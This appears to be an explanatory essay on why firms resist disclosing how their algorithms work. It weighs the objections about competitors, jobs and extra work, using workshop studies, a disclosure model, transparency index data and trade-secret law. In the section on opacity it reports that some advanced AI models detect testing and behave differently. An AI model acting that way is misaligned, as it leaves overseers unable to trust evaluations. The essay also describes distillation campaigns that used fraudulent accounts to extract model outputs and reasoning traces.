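# Why organisations resist disclosing how their algorithms work: competitors, jobs and extra work as objections to transparency

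## What firms are asked to disclose, and the three objections

Algorithmic transparency means making information about an algorithm and its decisions visible to the people who use it, oversee it or are affected by it. An algorithm here is any step-by-step procedure that turns data about a case into a score, a ranking or a decision. Banks use algorithms to accept or refuse loan applicants, employers use them to sort résumés, and news sites use them to choose which stories and comments readers see. Some are machine-learning systems, which derive their own rules from large numbers of past examples. Others are simple enough to work out on paper. *Algorithmic Transparency Playbook* (Bell, Stoyanovich and Nov, 2023), a guide for organisations, mentions schools that predict which pupils will fail by adding up grades, absences and detentions.

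Customers, regulators, journalists and people rejected by an algorithm often ask firms how their algorithms work, and firms often decline to say. Their reasons include that disclosure would help competitors, make staff worry about their jobs, and take time away from work on the product. The strength of these reasons depends heavily on what the firm would have to release and who would see it.

Knowing how an algorithm works can mean several things. Bell and colleagues compare an algorithm to a television set. A person may know what the set does, how to operate it with a remote control, or how its insides work well enough to repair it. Their definition of transparency covers all three kinds of knowledge. Their test is whether the information lets interested parties monitor, check and criticise the algorithm, or intervene.

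Explainability is narrower than transparency and concerns whether a person can follow how a model arrived at its output. Researchers have built many tools for this. One of the best known, SHAP, can estimate how much each fact about a loan applicant raised or lowered their score. A firm can use SHAP internally and publish nothing. It can also tell the public that it uses an algorithm, and where the data came from, without any such tool. *Transparency of What?* divides transparency into four forms, covering an algorithm's use, its data, the model and the individual decision, and finds that explanation methods help only with the last two. However, data scientists often say "explainability" when they mean transparency in general.

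Open-sourcing, the release of source code for anyone to read and reuse, is only one kind of disclosure. Bell and colleagues point out that lay readers learn very little from code, and that it may be of no use even to specialists without the data and the surrounding infrastructure. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a researcher in computational journalism, calls full release of source code "overkill in many if not most cases" in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2015). He notes that city inspectors publish restaurants' hygiene scores without publishing their recipes.

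Fairness is also a separate matter, since it concerns how an algorithm treats different groups. An algorithm can be fair or biased whether or not the firm discloses how it works, though disclosure makes bias easier to find. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists transparency, explainability and fairness under separate headings among the characteristics of a trustworthy system.

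### How much, and to whom

A demand for transparency can range from one line on an application form to disclosure of the entire program. A strong objection to one demand may have no force against another, so it helps to name the levels of disclosure in between.

| Level of disclosure | What the firm releases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fact of use | That an algorithm takes part in the decision | An employer's notice to job applicants that software processes their résumés |
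| The factors considered | What kinds of information the algorithm takes in, and roughly how much each counts | A lender's statement that income and credit history matter most, and education less |
| Error rates | How often the algorithm is wrong, and in which direction | The share of legitimate comments that a moderation tool blocks |
| A summary of the training data | Where the examples came from, whom they represent and who labelled them | A note on the age and source of the comments from which the tool learned |
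| Design and thresholds | The algorithm's goal, its exact weights and the score at which it acts | The score above which the tool removes a comment without human review |
| Code or trained parameters | The program itself, or the numbers that a model learned in training | A public copy of the source code |

Some places already require the lowest level of disclosure by law. Bell and colleagues report that New York City obliges companies to tell job applicants when an algorithm handles their résumés. They call this the easiest first step, and add that many organisations either take their use of algorithms for granted or deliberately hide it.

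Error rates and thresholds are more closely linked than the table suggests. A classifier can flag an innocent case or miss a guilty one, and tuning it to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Diakopoulos describes a Boston man whose driving licence was wrongly flagged as fraudulent by such a system, and who could not work until the authorities resolved the error. Setting the threshold therefore means deciding who should bear the mistakes. An outsider who knows only the error rates can see the result of that decision but not the reasons for it.

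The levels run from less to more revealing, but a firm can skip levels. A software firm could publish error rates without naming any of the factors its algorithm uses, just as carmakers publish crash-test results without engineering drawings. Some documents cover several levels at once. A model card, for instance, is a short standard document describing a model's purpose, performance and limits; the software company Salesforce began producing them in 2020. A disclosure may also concern a single decision rather than the whole system. US lenders that refuse an applicant on an algorithm's recommendation must give reasons, such as too many recently opened accounts with balances. The applicant learns something about the factors in that one case, but almost nothing about the rest of the design.

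What firms are asked to disclose also depends on the audience. Bell and colleagues name five groups with an interest in transparency: the practitioners who build an algorithm, the managers who oversee it, the people who use its output in their work (such as loan underwriters or hospital staff), the people about whom it decides, and the regulators and auditors who check that it complies with the law. A refused borrower wants to know why, and what to change before applying again. An auditor looking for bias needs error rates for each group of applicants, and perhaps the training data. Columbia Journalism Review describes a data investigation that disclosed its work in layers, with a methodology for curious readers and, beneath it, annotated source code for a tennis investigator who might want to rerun the analysis.

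Customers should also be on the list, because many organisations buy their algorithms and cannot pass on to the public what the vendor has kept back. Whatever a firm publishes also reaches its competitors, but it can avoid this by disclosing to a narrower audience. Tech Policy Press' *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options*, which surveys options for the systems that choose what people see on social media, includes research collaborations alongside documentation, data and code.

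### Secrecy, illiteracy and complexity

Firms have hidden only some of what outsiders fail to understand about algorithms. In a 2016 article, the scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity that earlier debate had conflated. The philosopher John Danaher explains them in Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016).

Deliberate opacity means that a firm withholds information it could give. Danaher's example is PageRank, the ranking method on which Google built its search engine. Google withholds the details partly to protect its lead over competitors and partly to stop website owners from manipulating their rankings. Open Government Partnership's *State of the Evidence Algorithmic Transparency* (2023) adds further motives, including state secrets, legal standards and privacy.

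Technical illiteracy can keep people from understanding an algorithm even when nobody has concealed anything. If every firm published its source code, most people would still be unable to read it. The remedies Burrell and Danaher discuss are educational. They include more teaching of programming and journalists who can explain code to the public.

The last kind is inherent in the system. A machine-learning model may weigh thousands of properties across billions of examples, and its rules may not match any reasons a person would recognise. Even its engineers may be unable to say why it classified a case as it did. Large software systems that many teams have patched together over the years can be nearly as hard to follow, even where each part was once clear.

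Disclosure solves the problem only when a system is opaque because its owner withholds access. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, illustrates this with COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model that anyone with statistical training could assess, but its owner withholds access by claiming trade secrecy. In contrast, some of the most advanced AI models detect when they are being tested and behave differently, and even full access to their trained parameters does not establish how they will act outside the test.

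All three objections defend deliberate opacity, though the label fits the objection about extra work a little awkwardly. A firm that has never measured its error rates would have to produce that information before releasing it, so it is declining to do the work rather than concealing what it knows. Diakopoulos notes a similar gap in US freedom-of-information law, which requires agencies to hand over existing documents but not to create new ones.

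### The New York University workshops

All three objections appear in *Making Transparency Advocates* (Bell and Stoyanovich, 2024), a small study of professionals. A decade of research had produced plenty of methods for explaining algorithms, but organisations had been slow to adopt them. The two New York University researchers designed a workshop to turn employees into "transparency advocates" who would press for openness from inside their own organisations, and gave it to professionals from news media and technology start-ups.

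Twenty-seven professionals took part. Fifteen completed one survey before and another after, so that the researchers could compare each person's answers. The researchers also conducted seven interviews.

The workshop included a role-play about a fictional news site with a tool for moderating readers' comments. The organisers assigned roles to participants, who wrote arguments for and against transparency on cards. The media professionals worked in four rooms, and the paper reproduces the cards from one. The cards against transparency read "It's taking our jobs!", "Helps out our competitors" and "It's more work...".

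The exercise also called for cards in favour of transparency. Data Responsibly's *Core Aspects of Transparency*, teaching material from the same research group, bases that case largely on the organisation's own interest. Transparency helps the organisation catch errors and unfair outcomes before they lead to costs and fines. It can also raise trust in a system and so improve the results. The third argument is that the law will soon require transparency, a prediction that the European Union's AI Act has since partly confirmed.

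The cards against transparency are short, and each leaves out a step. "It's taking our jobs!" appears to be a complaint about the moderation tool. It is an objection to transparency only if staff would otherwise not know what the tool does, or how much of their work it could do. "It's more work..." does not specify whose work. Developers might have to write the explanations, and moderators might have to read them and deal with readers' questions. "Helps out our competitors" is the clearest of the three, but a news site competes mainly on its reporting, and it is not obvious what a rival would gain from the site's comment filter.

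In the weeks after the workshop, some participants put it to use, for example by speaking up for transparency at an organisation-wide meeting on AI strategy. Bell and Stoyanovich conclude that there are degrees of advocacy, and that a person's field affects their willingness to advocate. They suggest that news and media professionals may be more willing to advocate transparency than people at start-ups, and they are right to be cautious with so few participants. One plausible explanation is that journalists are used to the idea that they owe the public some account of their methods. Another is that a start-up's algorithm may be its whole product, and the 2023 playbook singles out small start-ups as firms for which protecting intellectual property is often a major concern. The workshops did not test either explanation.

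The cards also cannot show how common the three objections are. People who give up their time for a workshop on transparency probably care about it already, so they are a poor sample of their colleagues, let alone of the executives who decide what a firm publishes. The assigned roles are a bigger problem, because a participant playing a sceptic had to think of something sceptical. A card therefore records an argument that someone found easy to imagine, whether or not anyone at a real news site had ever made it. The cards are best used as a source of arguments to examine, and the evidence for or against those arguments has to come from elsewhere.

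### Other records of the same objections

In their earlier playbook, Bell, Stoyanovich and their colleague Oded Nov list and answer six objections to transparency that they say lead organisations to avoid or neglect it.

The first claim is that transparency costs too much. Bell and colleagues reply that people grossly overstate the costs and forget the savings, and they cite the $5 billion penalty that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on Facebook in 2019. The example is weak because that case was mainly about how the company had handled its users' personal data. They answer the claim that transparent algorithms are less accurate by saying that simpler models often perform as well as complex ones. They reject the idea that transparency requires open-sourcing, and they respond to the worry about privacy by saying that it never requires a firm to expose sensitive data. They also observe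 that manipulation happens even without transparency, since some job applicants already add invisible keywords in white text to their résumés to fool the software.

Their answer on intellectual property is the most guarded. They admit that it would be "untruthful" to deny any conflict between transparency and protecting intellectual property, and they recommend disclosing some elements of an algorithm and withholding others. The admission carries some weight because they want more disclosure.

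The workshop card "Helps out our competitors" closely matches the list's claim about intellectual property, and "It's more work..." closely matches its claim about costs. Nothing on the list matches the fear about jobs. That may mean the objection is rare, or that people seldom raise it with researchers who ask about transparency. Its absence suggests that the participants thought of it themselves and did not take it from their teachers' list. The list is limited as evidence because its compilers wrote it to equip advocates with replies and do not report how many firms raise each claim.

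In spring 2015, Diakopoulos led a workshop at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, where about 50 people from the news media and academia discussed three uses of algorithms in journalism: automatically written articles, simulation and prediction in storytelling, and the automated selection of content. Diakopoulos and Koliska (2017) analysed the discussions as focus groups in *Algorithmic Transparency in the News Media*. Participants identified many things a newsroom could disclose about its data, its models, the inferences those models make and the interface readers see, but they were less sure what reason a newsroom would have to disclose them.

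Some of their doubts concerned the work that disclosure would involve, such as preparing data, writing documentation, tidying source code and running benchmark tests. One question was how being transparent would "offset loss of revenue". They also thought that revealing parts of a proprietary system might damage an organisation's technological advantage or open the system to manipulation. Some did not see manipulation as a loss, arguing that people will game a system whatever its owner does, and that publishing the rules at least gives everybody the same chance. Another worry, that too much information would overwhelm readers, does not appear on any of the three workshop cards.

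People in newsrooms had raised the objections about competitors and extra work years before the New York University workshops, and without a script telling them to object. The two records are only partly independent. Both come from New York universities and draw on the news media, and the playbook defines transparency in nearly the same words as Diakopoulos and Koliska, so its compilers evidently knew that research. But the participants were different people, which matters more in judging whether anyone outside a role-play believes these objections. Diakopoulos and Koliska do not report fear for jobs among the main obstacles. Studies of transparency contain by far the least evidence on this objection of the three, so the evidence has to come largely from research on workplaces.

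A firm's stated reason may also not be its real one. Tow Center's *Transparency*, a chapter on how journalists can investigate algorithms, gives the familiar motives of trade secrets and gaming, but adds that corporations are unlikely to reveal anything that would damage their reputation or make a product harder to sell. A firm with an embarrassing error rate therefore has an incentive to talk about its competitors instead. The argument about competitors may still be sound, but it should be judged on its merits, and the fact that many firms make it is not evidence that it is right.

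### The three arguments

The objection about competition is that revealing how an algorithm works gives rivals knowledge they did not pay for, so the firm loses part of the advantage that made the algorithm worth building.

The jobs objection is that revealing what an algorithm does shows staff which of their tasks it could take over, and that their alarm would harm the firm more than staying silent does.

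The extra-work objection is that preparing, checking and updating a disclosure takes time that skilled people could spend more usefully on the product.

The three objections apply to different kinds of disclosure. A competitor learns almost nothing from being told that a news site filters its comments by algorithm, but a moderator who did not know about the filter may start to worry about their job. A confidential report to an auditor keeps the design from competitors, but writing it is still extra work.

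## Could competitors gain from the disclosure?

The workshop card that read "Helps out our competitors" shortens an argument with five premises:

- Competitors do not already have the information.
- The information is valuable to the firm because competitors lack it.
- The disclosure that someone is asking for would pass it on to them.
- The firm would lose more this way than it would gain from disclosing.
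- The firm's loss is also a loss to society.

A firm can ignore the effect on society when it decides for itself what to publish. But that effect matters when the firm asks a legislature or court to excuse it from disclosing, because a law can reasonably impose a loss on one company if everyone else gains more.

The objection fails if any of these premises is false. Rivals of the news site in the workshop probably do not know the score at which its comment filter acts, but the site would lose almost nothing by telling them, though a company that sells comment filters to newspapers could lose a great deal.

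### What competitors know, and what it is worth

Firms that use algorithms to score people are usually right that their competitors don't know how the algorithms work and would struggle to find out. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, compare such algorithms with industrial processes. A manufacturer may keep its process secret, but competitors can buy the product and take it apart. A lender's algorithm, by contrast, produces thousands of separate decisions, and each applicant sees only their own. Often only the lender can tell how good the decisions were. If it is also the only firm that holds the data behind the algorithm, competitors can neither reverse-engineer the algorithm nor arrive at it independently.

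Organisations have a weaker case when they argue that the disclosed information would be valuable to competitors. The law professors Cofone and Strandburg point out that decision-makers often get the crucial data cheaply, as a by-product of other business. If the advantage lies in the data, describing the algorithm gives away little of that advantage. A bank that learned that a competitor gives income far more weight than education would still lack the competitor's repayment records and have to find the right weights for its own customers.

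Developers of large AI models sell access to the public, so competitors can study the output like any other customer, but some facts stay hidden. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, complains that the leading developers do not publish how much computation they used to train their models. Outside researchers have no estimate for about half the models, and their other estimates can be off by a factor of 30. Ritchie thinks the companies could release the figures within a day, and the work involved is probably that small. The competitive harm is less clear. Ritchie wants the figures because they would help show whether progress comes from more computing power or from better methods, and a competitor deciding whether to buy chips or hire researchers would want to know that too.

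Advantages in this industry also fade quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download, at about four months. A developer that waited a year before publishing a full technical account would be describing a model that others had probably already matched. The objection is therefore stronger against immediate disclosure than delayed disclosure. However, some competitors may have closed the gap by copying, though not from documents.

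### Copying from explanations and copying from the product

Cofone and Strandburg argue that firms can publish their algorithms' error rates, and how the errors are distributed across different groups, without endangering trade secrets. These figures describe an algorithm's results, and a competitor cannot work out the method from them.

Naming the method is riskier. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, list the violation of trade secrets as one of seven costs of explaining algorithms. They suggest that companies selling data analysis might find it harder to compete if they regularly had to reveal even the kinds of algorithm they use. Disclosing source code would probably help competitors most, although most other readers would learn very little from it.

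Explanations of single decisions can reveal a good deal, even though they look safe by comparison. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019), the computer scientists Smitha Milli, Ludwig Schmidt, Anca Dragan and Moritz Hardt studied explanations that take the form of a gradient, which lists, for each factor, how much the score would change if that factor changed slightly.

The simplest case is a score that is a weighted sum of 100 factors plus a constant. Someone who sees only the scores needs 101 well-chosen queries to find the 100 weights and the constant, because each score gives one equation. If they also see the gradient, they need only one query, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the list of weights, and the score then gives the constant.

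Milli and colleagues proved a related result for a small neural network with a single hidden layer. Such a network computes different weighted sums for different inputs, and the gradient jumps wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. An attacker who locates the jumps can recover the units one at a time. The number of queries needed depends on the number of hidden units, not the number of factors the network takes in. In their experiments, attacks that used gradients needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than attacks that used predictions alone.

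This attack is not a good reason for lenders to stop explaining their decisions. It requires exact gradients for many inputs that the attacker chooses, and the networks involved were tiny by today's standards. Telling a refused borrower that they have too many recently opened accounts reveals far less than a gradient would. A competitor would have to pose as a very large number of applicants to learn much, and the lender could limit how many explanations it gives.

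Today's AI developers complain mostly about a different kind of copying called distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025.

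Both companies have a commercial interest in these accusations, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for limits on chip exports to China. If the accusations are accurate, the laboratories learned from the answers that the product gives to customers, and a description of Claude's training data or error rates would have added little. Anthropic's countermeasures therefore focus on access. It looks for suspicious patterns of use, checks certain types of account more strictly, and is working on ways to make its outputs less useful for training. Publishing a model card does not affect this kind of copying, so distillation is a poor reason for a developer to withhold one.

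Reasoning traces, the text that a model produces as it works towards an answer, are an exception. A customer can read a trace as an explanation of the answer. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished response, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, also singles out exact reasoning traces for protection, though on grounds of cyber safety. The trade-off resembles the one that Milli and colleagues found with gradients, in that a competitor can imitate a system more easily when the firm explains each output more fully. Developers have a real competitive reason to keep full traces from the public, though not from an auditor bound to confidentiality.

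### When silence costs more than disclosure

A firm that discloses something useful to competitors may still benefit overall, depending on how customers would interpret its silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that silence can hurt a firm because customers may assume it is hiding something bad.

Suppose many firms sell algorithms whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost, but cannot lie about it. Buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. If every firm stays silent, buyers pay the average, which is 50. A firm with a quality of 80 can then earn 30 more by disclosing, and every other firm above 50 also gains. Once those firms have disclosed, buyers know that a silent firm's quality is between 0 and 50, so they pay it only 25. Now the firms above 25 disclose, then those above 12.5,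 and so on, until only the worst firm has nothing to gain. Buyers therefore correctly take silence as a sign of low quality.

In practice, many firms stay silent. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia suggested that they do so because of a proprietary cost, the loss a firm suffers when others use what it has disclosed. He was writing about managers and investors, but the reasoning also applies to algorithms and their buyers.

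Let *c* be the cost of disclosure and *t* the quality at which a firm does equally well whether or not it discloses. Firms below *t* stay silent, and buyers pay them their average quality, *t*/2. A firm at *t* that discloses receives *t* from buyers and keeps *t* − *c* after the cost. Since this firm does equally well by staying silent, *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

| Cost of disclosure | Firms that disclose | Share of firms that stay silent | What buyers pay a silent firm |
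|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All but the very worst | Almost none | 0 |
| 10 | Those above 20 | 20% | 10 |
| 30 | Those above 60 | 60% | 30 |
| 50 or more | None | 100% | 50 |

The share of firms that stay silent rises twice as fast as the cost of disclosing. At a cost of 50, even a perfect firm gains nothing by disclosing, because it would be left with 50, the same amount buyers pay firms that disclose nothing. The model therefore gives the objection some support, since a firm can have a sound reason to stay silent and a moderate cost is enough to keep most firms in a market from disclosing.

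In the example, however, the firms that stay silent are the weaker ones. This is awkward for a firm that cites its competitors as a reason for silence, because that reason implies the firm has something worth copying. But the example assumes that every firm loses as much by disclosing, and a firm with an excellent algorithm probably has more to lose.

Suppose instead that disclosure would cost the best tenth of firms 70 and everyone else 10. The best tenth now stay silent too. Buyers cannot tell them from the weak firms, so they pay every silent firm the average quality of both groups, (*t*²/2 + 950)/(*t* + 10), where 950 is the top ten points of quality multiplied by their average of 95. A firm at the threshold, *t*, is indifferent between silence and disclosure when this average equals *t* − 10, which puts *t* at about 46. With a uniform cost of 10, the threshold was only 20. Firms with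 a quality between 20 and 46, which would otherwise have disclosed, now do better by staying silent alongside the few firms with real secrets. Buyers pay every silent firm about 36, which the best firms accept because even a perfect one would keep only 30 after disclosing. So a few firms in an industry can truthfully claim to have valuable secrets, while many more make the same claim because buyers cannot tell them apart.

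The most important thing the model leaves out is partial disclosure. Its firms either prove their quality and pay the proprietary cost, or reveal nothing. A real firm can publish its algorithm's error rates and keep the design secret. Buyers mainly want to know how well the algorithm works, while competitors are mainly interested in the design, so the proprietary cost falls close to zero and Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning applies again. Buyers should then be suspicious of a firm that withholds its error rates for fear of competitors. Competitors could use poor error rates to win customers, but the firm would be losing those customers because a better product was available, not because its design had been copied.

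The model also depends on buyers noticing silence and knowing that the firm has measured its quality. If a firm may never have run the tests, its silence is weaker evidence of a bad result. Someone also has to check the disclosures, since firms can lie. The people who most want transparency are often not the buyers. A refused borrower did not choose the bank's scoring algorithm and cannot pay less for it. Even the bank may struggle to judge the algorithm's quality, because it sees which accepted applicants defaulted but never learns whether the rejected ones would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg compare decision-making algorithms to credence goods, economists' term for products whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. In such markets a firm can stay silent without losing many customers.

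### What AI developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows what firms choose to publish about their foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models that other products build on. Researchers from Stanford and other American universities score the developers on 100 yes-or-no criteria, on topics such as training data, computing power, risks and effects on society.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but up from 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14. xAI later went to court against a Californian law on disclosing training data, partly on trade-secret grounds. The December 2025 edition of the index appears to be the latest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026)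 cites the decline, and researchers were still using the 2025 criteria in October 2026.

The fall from 58 to about 41 exaggerates the change in behaviour, because the researchers made several criteria stricter when they rewrote them in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's project web page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had to collect the information for six companies themselves, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

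Some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the team, reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, and that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

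When some competitors publish a piece of information, this suggests, but does not prove, that publishing it does little commercial harm. IBM even describes its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and gives auditors and other outside parties access to the data. Wan and colleagues come close to inferring that disclosure does little harm when they attribute the differences in scores mainly to how highly each company prioritises transparency, rather than to pressures on the whole industry.

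The worked example shows that a firm may disclose even when the cost is substantial, as long as the benefit is greater. At a cost of 30, a firm with a quality of 80 still discloses, because it keeps 50 that way and would get only 30 by staying silent. IBM may gain more from transparency than its competitors would. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. On the criteria about how a company built its model, Stanford CRFM reports that business-to-business companies earned about five times as many points as the others. Business customers can ask for documents before they sign a contract, and a supplier that refuses may lose the sale. Few people who use Midjourney to make a picture ask where the training data came from. IBM may also have less to lose, if the leading laboratories have little interest in copying its models.

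The inference works better for one item at a time. If companies with very different businesses all publish the same fact, a competitor that calls it a vital secret should explain why its own case is different. Stanford CRFM found that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for information about the model, such as its size and architecture, though other companies publish such details. The scoring is strict, however, so a company that discloses part of what a criterion requires can still earn no points.

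Comparing a firm with its own past is also fairer than comparing it with IBM. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 of the index's criteria, all about the initial training of a model, to 41 releases from 17 families of models. They made 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family. The score fell in eleven cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed its data sources and how heavily it drew on each, while its later reports gave only broad descriptions or categories. Publishing the sources once did not stop Meta from releasing more models. Meta may have disclosed less later because the information became more valuable as competition increased, or because it feared copyright claims, a reason unrelated to competitors.

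The competitor argument seems even stranger for open-weight models, because their developers let competitors download the finished model but withhold details of how they made it. The 27 open-weight releases that Islam and Zaman examined met an average of about 5 of the 24 criteria, and none disclosed enough for an outsider to replicate the training data. Mozilla also looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe.

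A competitor with a model's trained parameters can run and adapt it, but needs to know how it was made to build the next one. The developers' main secret would then be how they choose and prepare their data, and they would have no competitive reason to withhold most of the other items in the index, such as their acceptable use policies or the results of their risk tests.

### Whether the firm's loss is society's loss

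Even if a firm would lose more by disclosing than it would gain in trust and customers, a competitor may gain much of what the firm loses, and customers may gain from lower prices. Society loses only if disclosure does some further harm, and the harm usually cited is reduced innovation. If competitors can copy an algorithm at once, they can undercut its developer before it has recovered its investment, and other developers may then decide not to invest.

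Cofone and Strandburg accept the logic but think it covers few cases. In their view, secrecy serves innovation only where a developer could not recover its investment in another way, and often it could. The first firm in a market has a head start, some products become more useful as more people use them, and patents or copyright protect others. A government agency that commissions an algorithm can pay for the development in the contract. If it builds the algorithm itself, the public has already paid. The argument for secrecy therefore applies mainly to algorithms that firms build and use commercially, and to ready-made products that they sell to many customers. New York City does not sell the lottery that assigns children to its schools, but its school officials have still cited trade secrecy as one reason for not explaining it.

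Trade secret law was not designed to protect secrets for ever. Competitors may legally reverse-engineer a product or invent it independently, and for most industrial inventions the time this takes is roughly in line with what the invention cost to develop. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this is not true of algorithms that make decisions about people. A lender's algorithm may cost little to build from data the lender already had, yet be impossible for anyone else to work out. The secret can then outlast any period the lender needed to recover its costs, which weakens firms' claim that innovation depends on secrecy.

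Protecting a firm's profits through secrecy can also reward poor algorithms instead of encouraging better ones. If buyers cannot judge quality, the firm may profit as much from a poor algorithm as from a good one. Cofone and Strandburg base their proposed test for when the law should require disclosure partly on this reasoning.

Competitors may also improve on what they learn. Patent law gives inventors a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how their inventions work. Cofone and Strandburg cite research finding that these mandatory disclosures encouraged further innovation, though they imposed costs on the firms that made them. But the comparison with patents somewhat overstates the case for transparency, because a patent holder can still sue imitators after publication, while the owner of a published trade secret generally cannot.

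People in the industry disagree on this same point when it comes to distillation. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or mount cyberattacks. That would harm society regardless of its effect on Anthropic's profits. According to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026), Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, would take no action against the copying and suggests that American developers might do it too. Tan's companies could benefit from cheaper models, just as Anthropic benefits from more expensive ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, adds that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, so both countries' industries have gained from using each other's work.

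Some people argue that disclosure would hurt small firms most. In 2017 Google told a British parliamentary committee that weaker protection for trade secrets would be "especially damaging for new entrants", because established firms have the resources to imitate them quickly. The Register's *Transparent algorithms?* reports that the trade association TechUK shared Google's concern about innovation. Google was itself an established firm with an interest in protecting its trade secrets. Beaudouin and colleagues, who had no such interest, also write that too much transparency could hurt smaller competitors more than big ones, but they offer no data.

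Competitors could plausibly gain from disclosure, because a start-up may have one good idea and no brand, while a large competitor can assign fifty engineers to copying it. Firms' choices about what to publish do not show whether this happens. Writer and AI21 Labs came second and third in the 2025 index, while Mistral and Midjourney came near the bottom, and all four are far smaller than Google or Amazon. The index also does not measure what happened to any of them afterwards.

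Small firms can lose from secrecy as well. Many of them build products on other companies' models and have to choose a supplier with little information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that transparency can promote competition, for instance by revealing that one developer has an exclusive licence to important data. Bommasani also works on the transparency index, so the report is not an independent source on this point. But it also lists competition as an argument against transparency, and suggests that in some cases developers should disclose only to a government agency or an accredited auditor. This would suit a small vendor with one ready-made product, no patent and much larger competitors. Publishing its design could ruin such a vendor, but it could still publish its error rates.

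## Trade secret claims in court

A firm usually doesn't have to justify keeping its algorithm secret unless a law requires disclosure or someone the algorithm has harmed goes to court. In those cases, the objection about competitors tends to become a trade secret claim. Whether the claim succeeds depends a good deal on which side has the burden of proof, and on whether the algorithm would be disclosed to the public or only to a judge.

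### What counts as a trade secret

American and European law define trade secrets in much the same way. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act covers information that has economic value because it is not generally known, if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. California's statute is very similar. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive sets three conditions. People who normally deal with such information must not already know it or have easy access to it, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

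Most technology firms can show that they take reasonable steps to keep their information secret, since they already restrict access to their systems and make employees sign confidentiality agreements. Showing that the secrecy has value is harder and depends on how specific the information is. Hattingh (2026) notes in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that a recipe or manufacturing instructions qualify more easily than general information, because a competitor can use the details to copy the product.

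A general description of an algorithm usually fails the test for a trade secret, because people in the trade already know it or would save very little work by learning it. For example, any competitor could guess that the comment filter from the New York University workshop learned from old comments that moderators had labelled. But a particular method for finding comments that the moderators had labelled wrongly might be new, and a competitor who read a description of it could use it the next day.

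A combination of public facts can be a trade secret if nobody else knows the combination. The EU directive expressly provides for this, and American courts have accepted it. Training data taken entirely from public websites might therefore qualify if the developer's choice of websites was unusual and valuable.

A patent applicant has to convince an examiner, but no office examines or registers trade secrets, so a firm can call almost anything a trade secret until someone challenges the claim in court.

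Even a genuine trade secret does not automatically excuse a firm from a disclosure law. Trade secret law mainly gives owners a remedy against people who steal or misuse their information. An American firm that wants to challenge a disclosure law has to invoke the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property under this clause.

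Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, expects AI companies to use this argument more than other industries have, partly because they have few alternatives to trade secrecy. A model's trained parameters come from a mathematical process rather than a human author, so copyright probably does not cover them. Patents do not cover abstract ideas, and a new algorithm can count as one. Much of the industry's progress comes from better data selection and accumulated know-how, which are hard to define in a patent application.

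### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

The main test so far is *xAI v. Bonta*, a challenge to California's AB 2013. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It applies to systems available to Californians, including those released since the start of 2022.

The summary has to cover twelve topics. The developer must describe the data's sources or owners, the types of data, the number of data points (a range is enough), and how the data serves the system's purpose. The developer must also disclose whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, whether it was bought or licensed, and whether synthetic (computer-generated) data was used. The last three topics are any cleaning or processing, the period of collection, and the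 date of first use.

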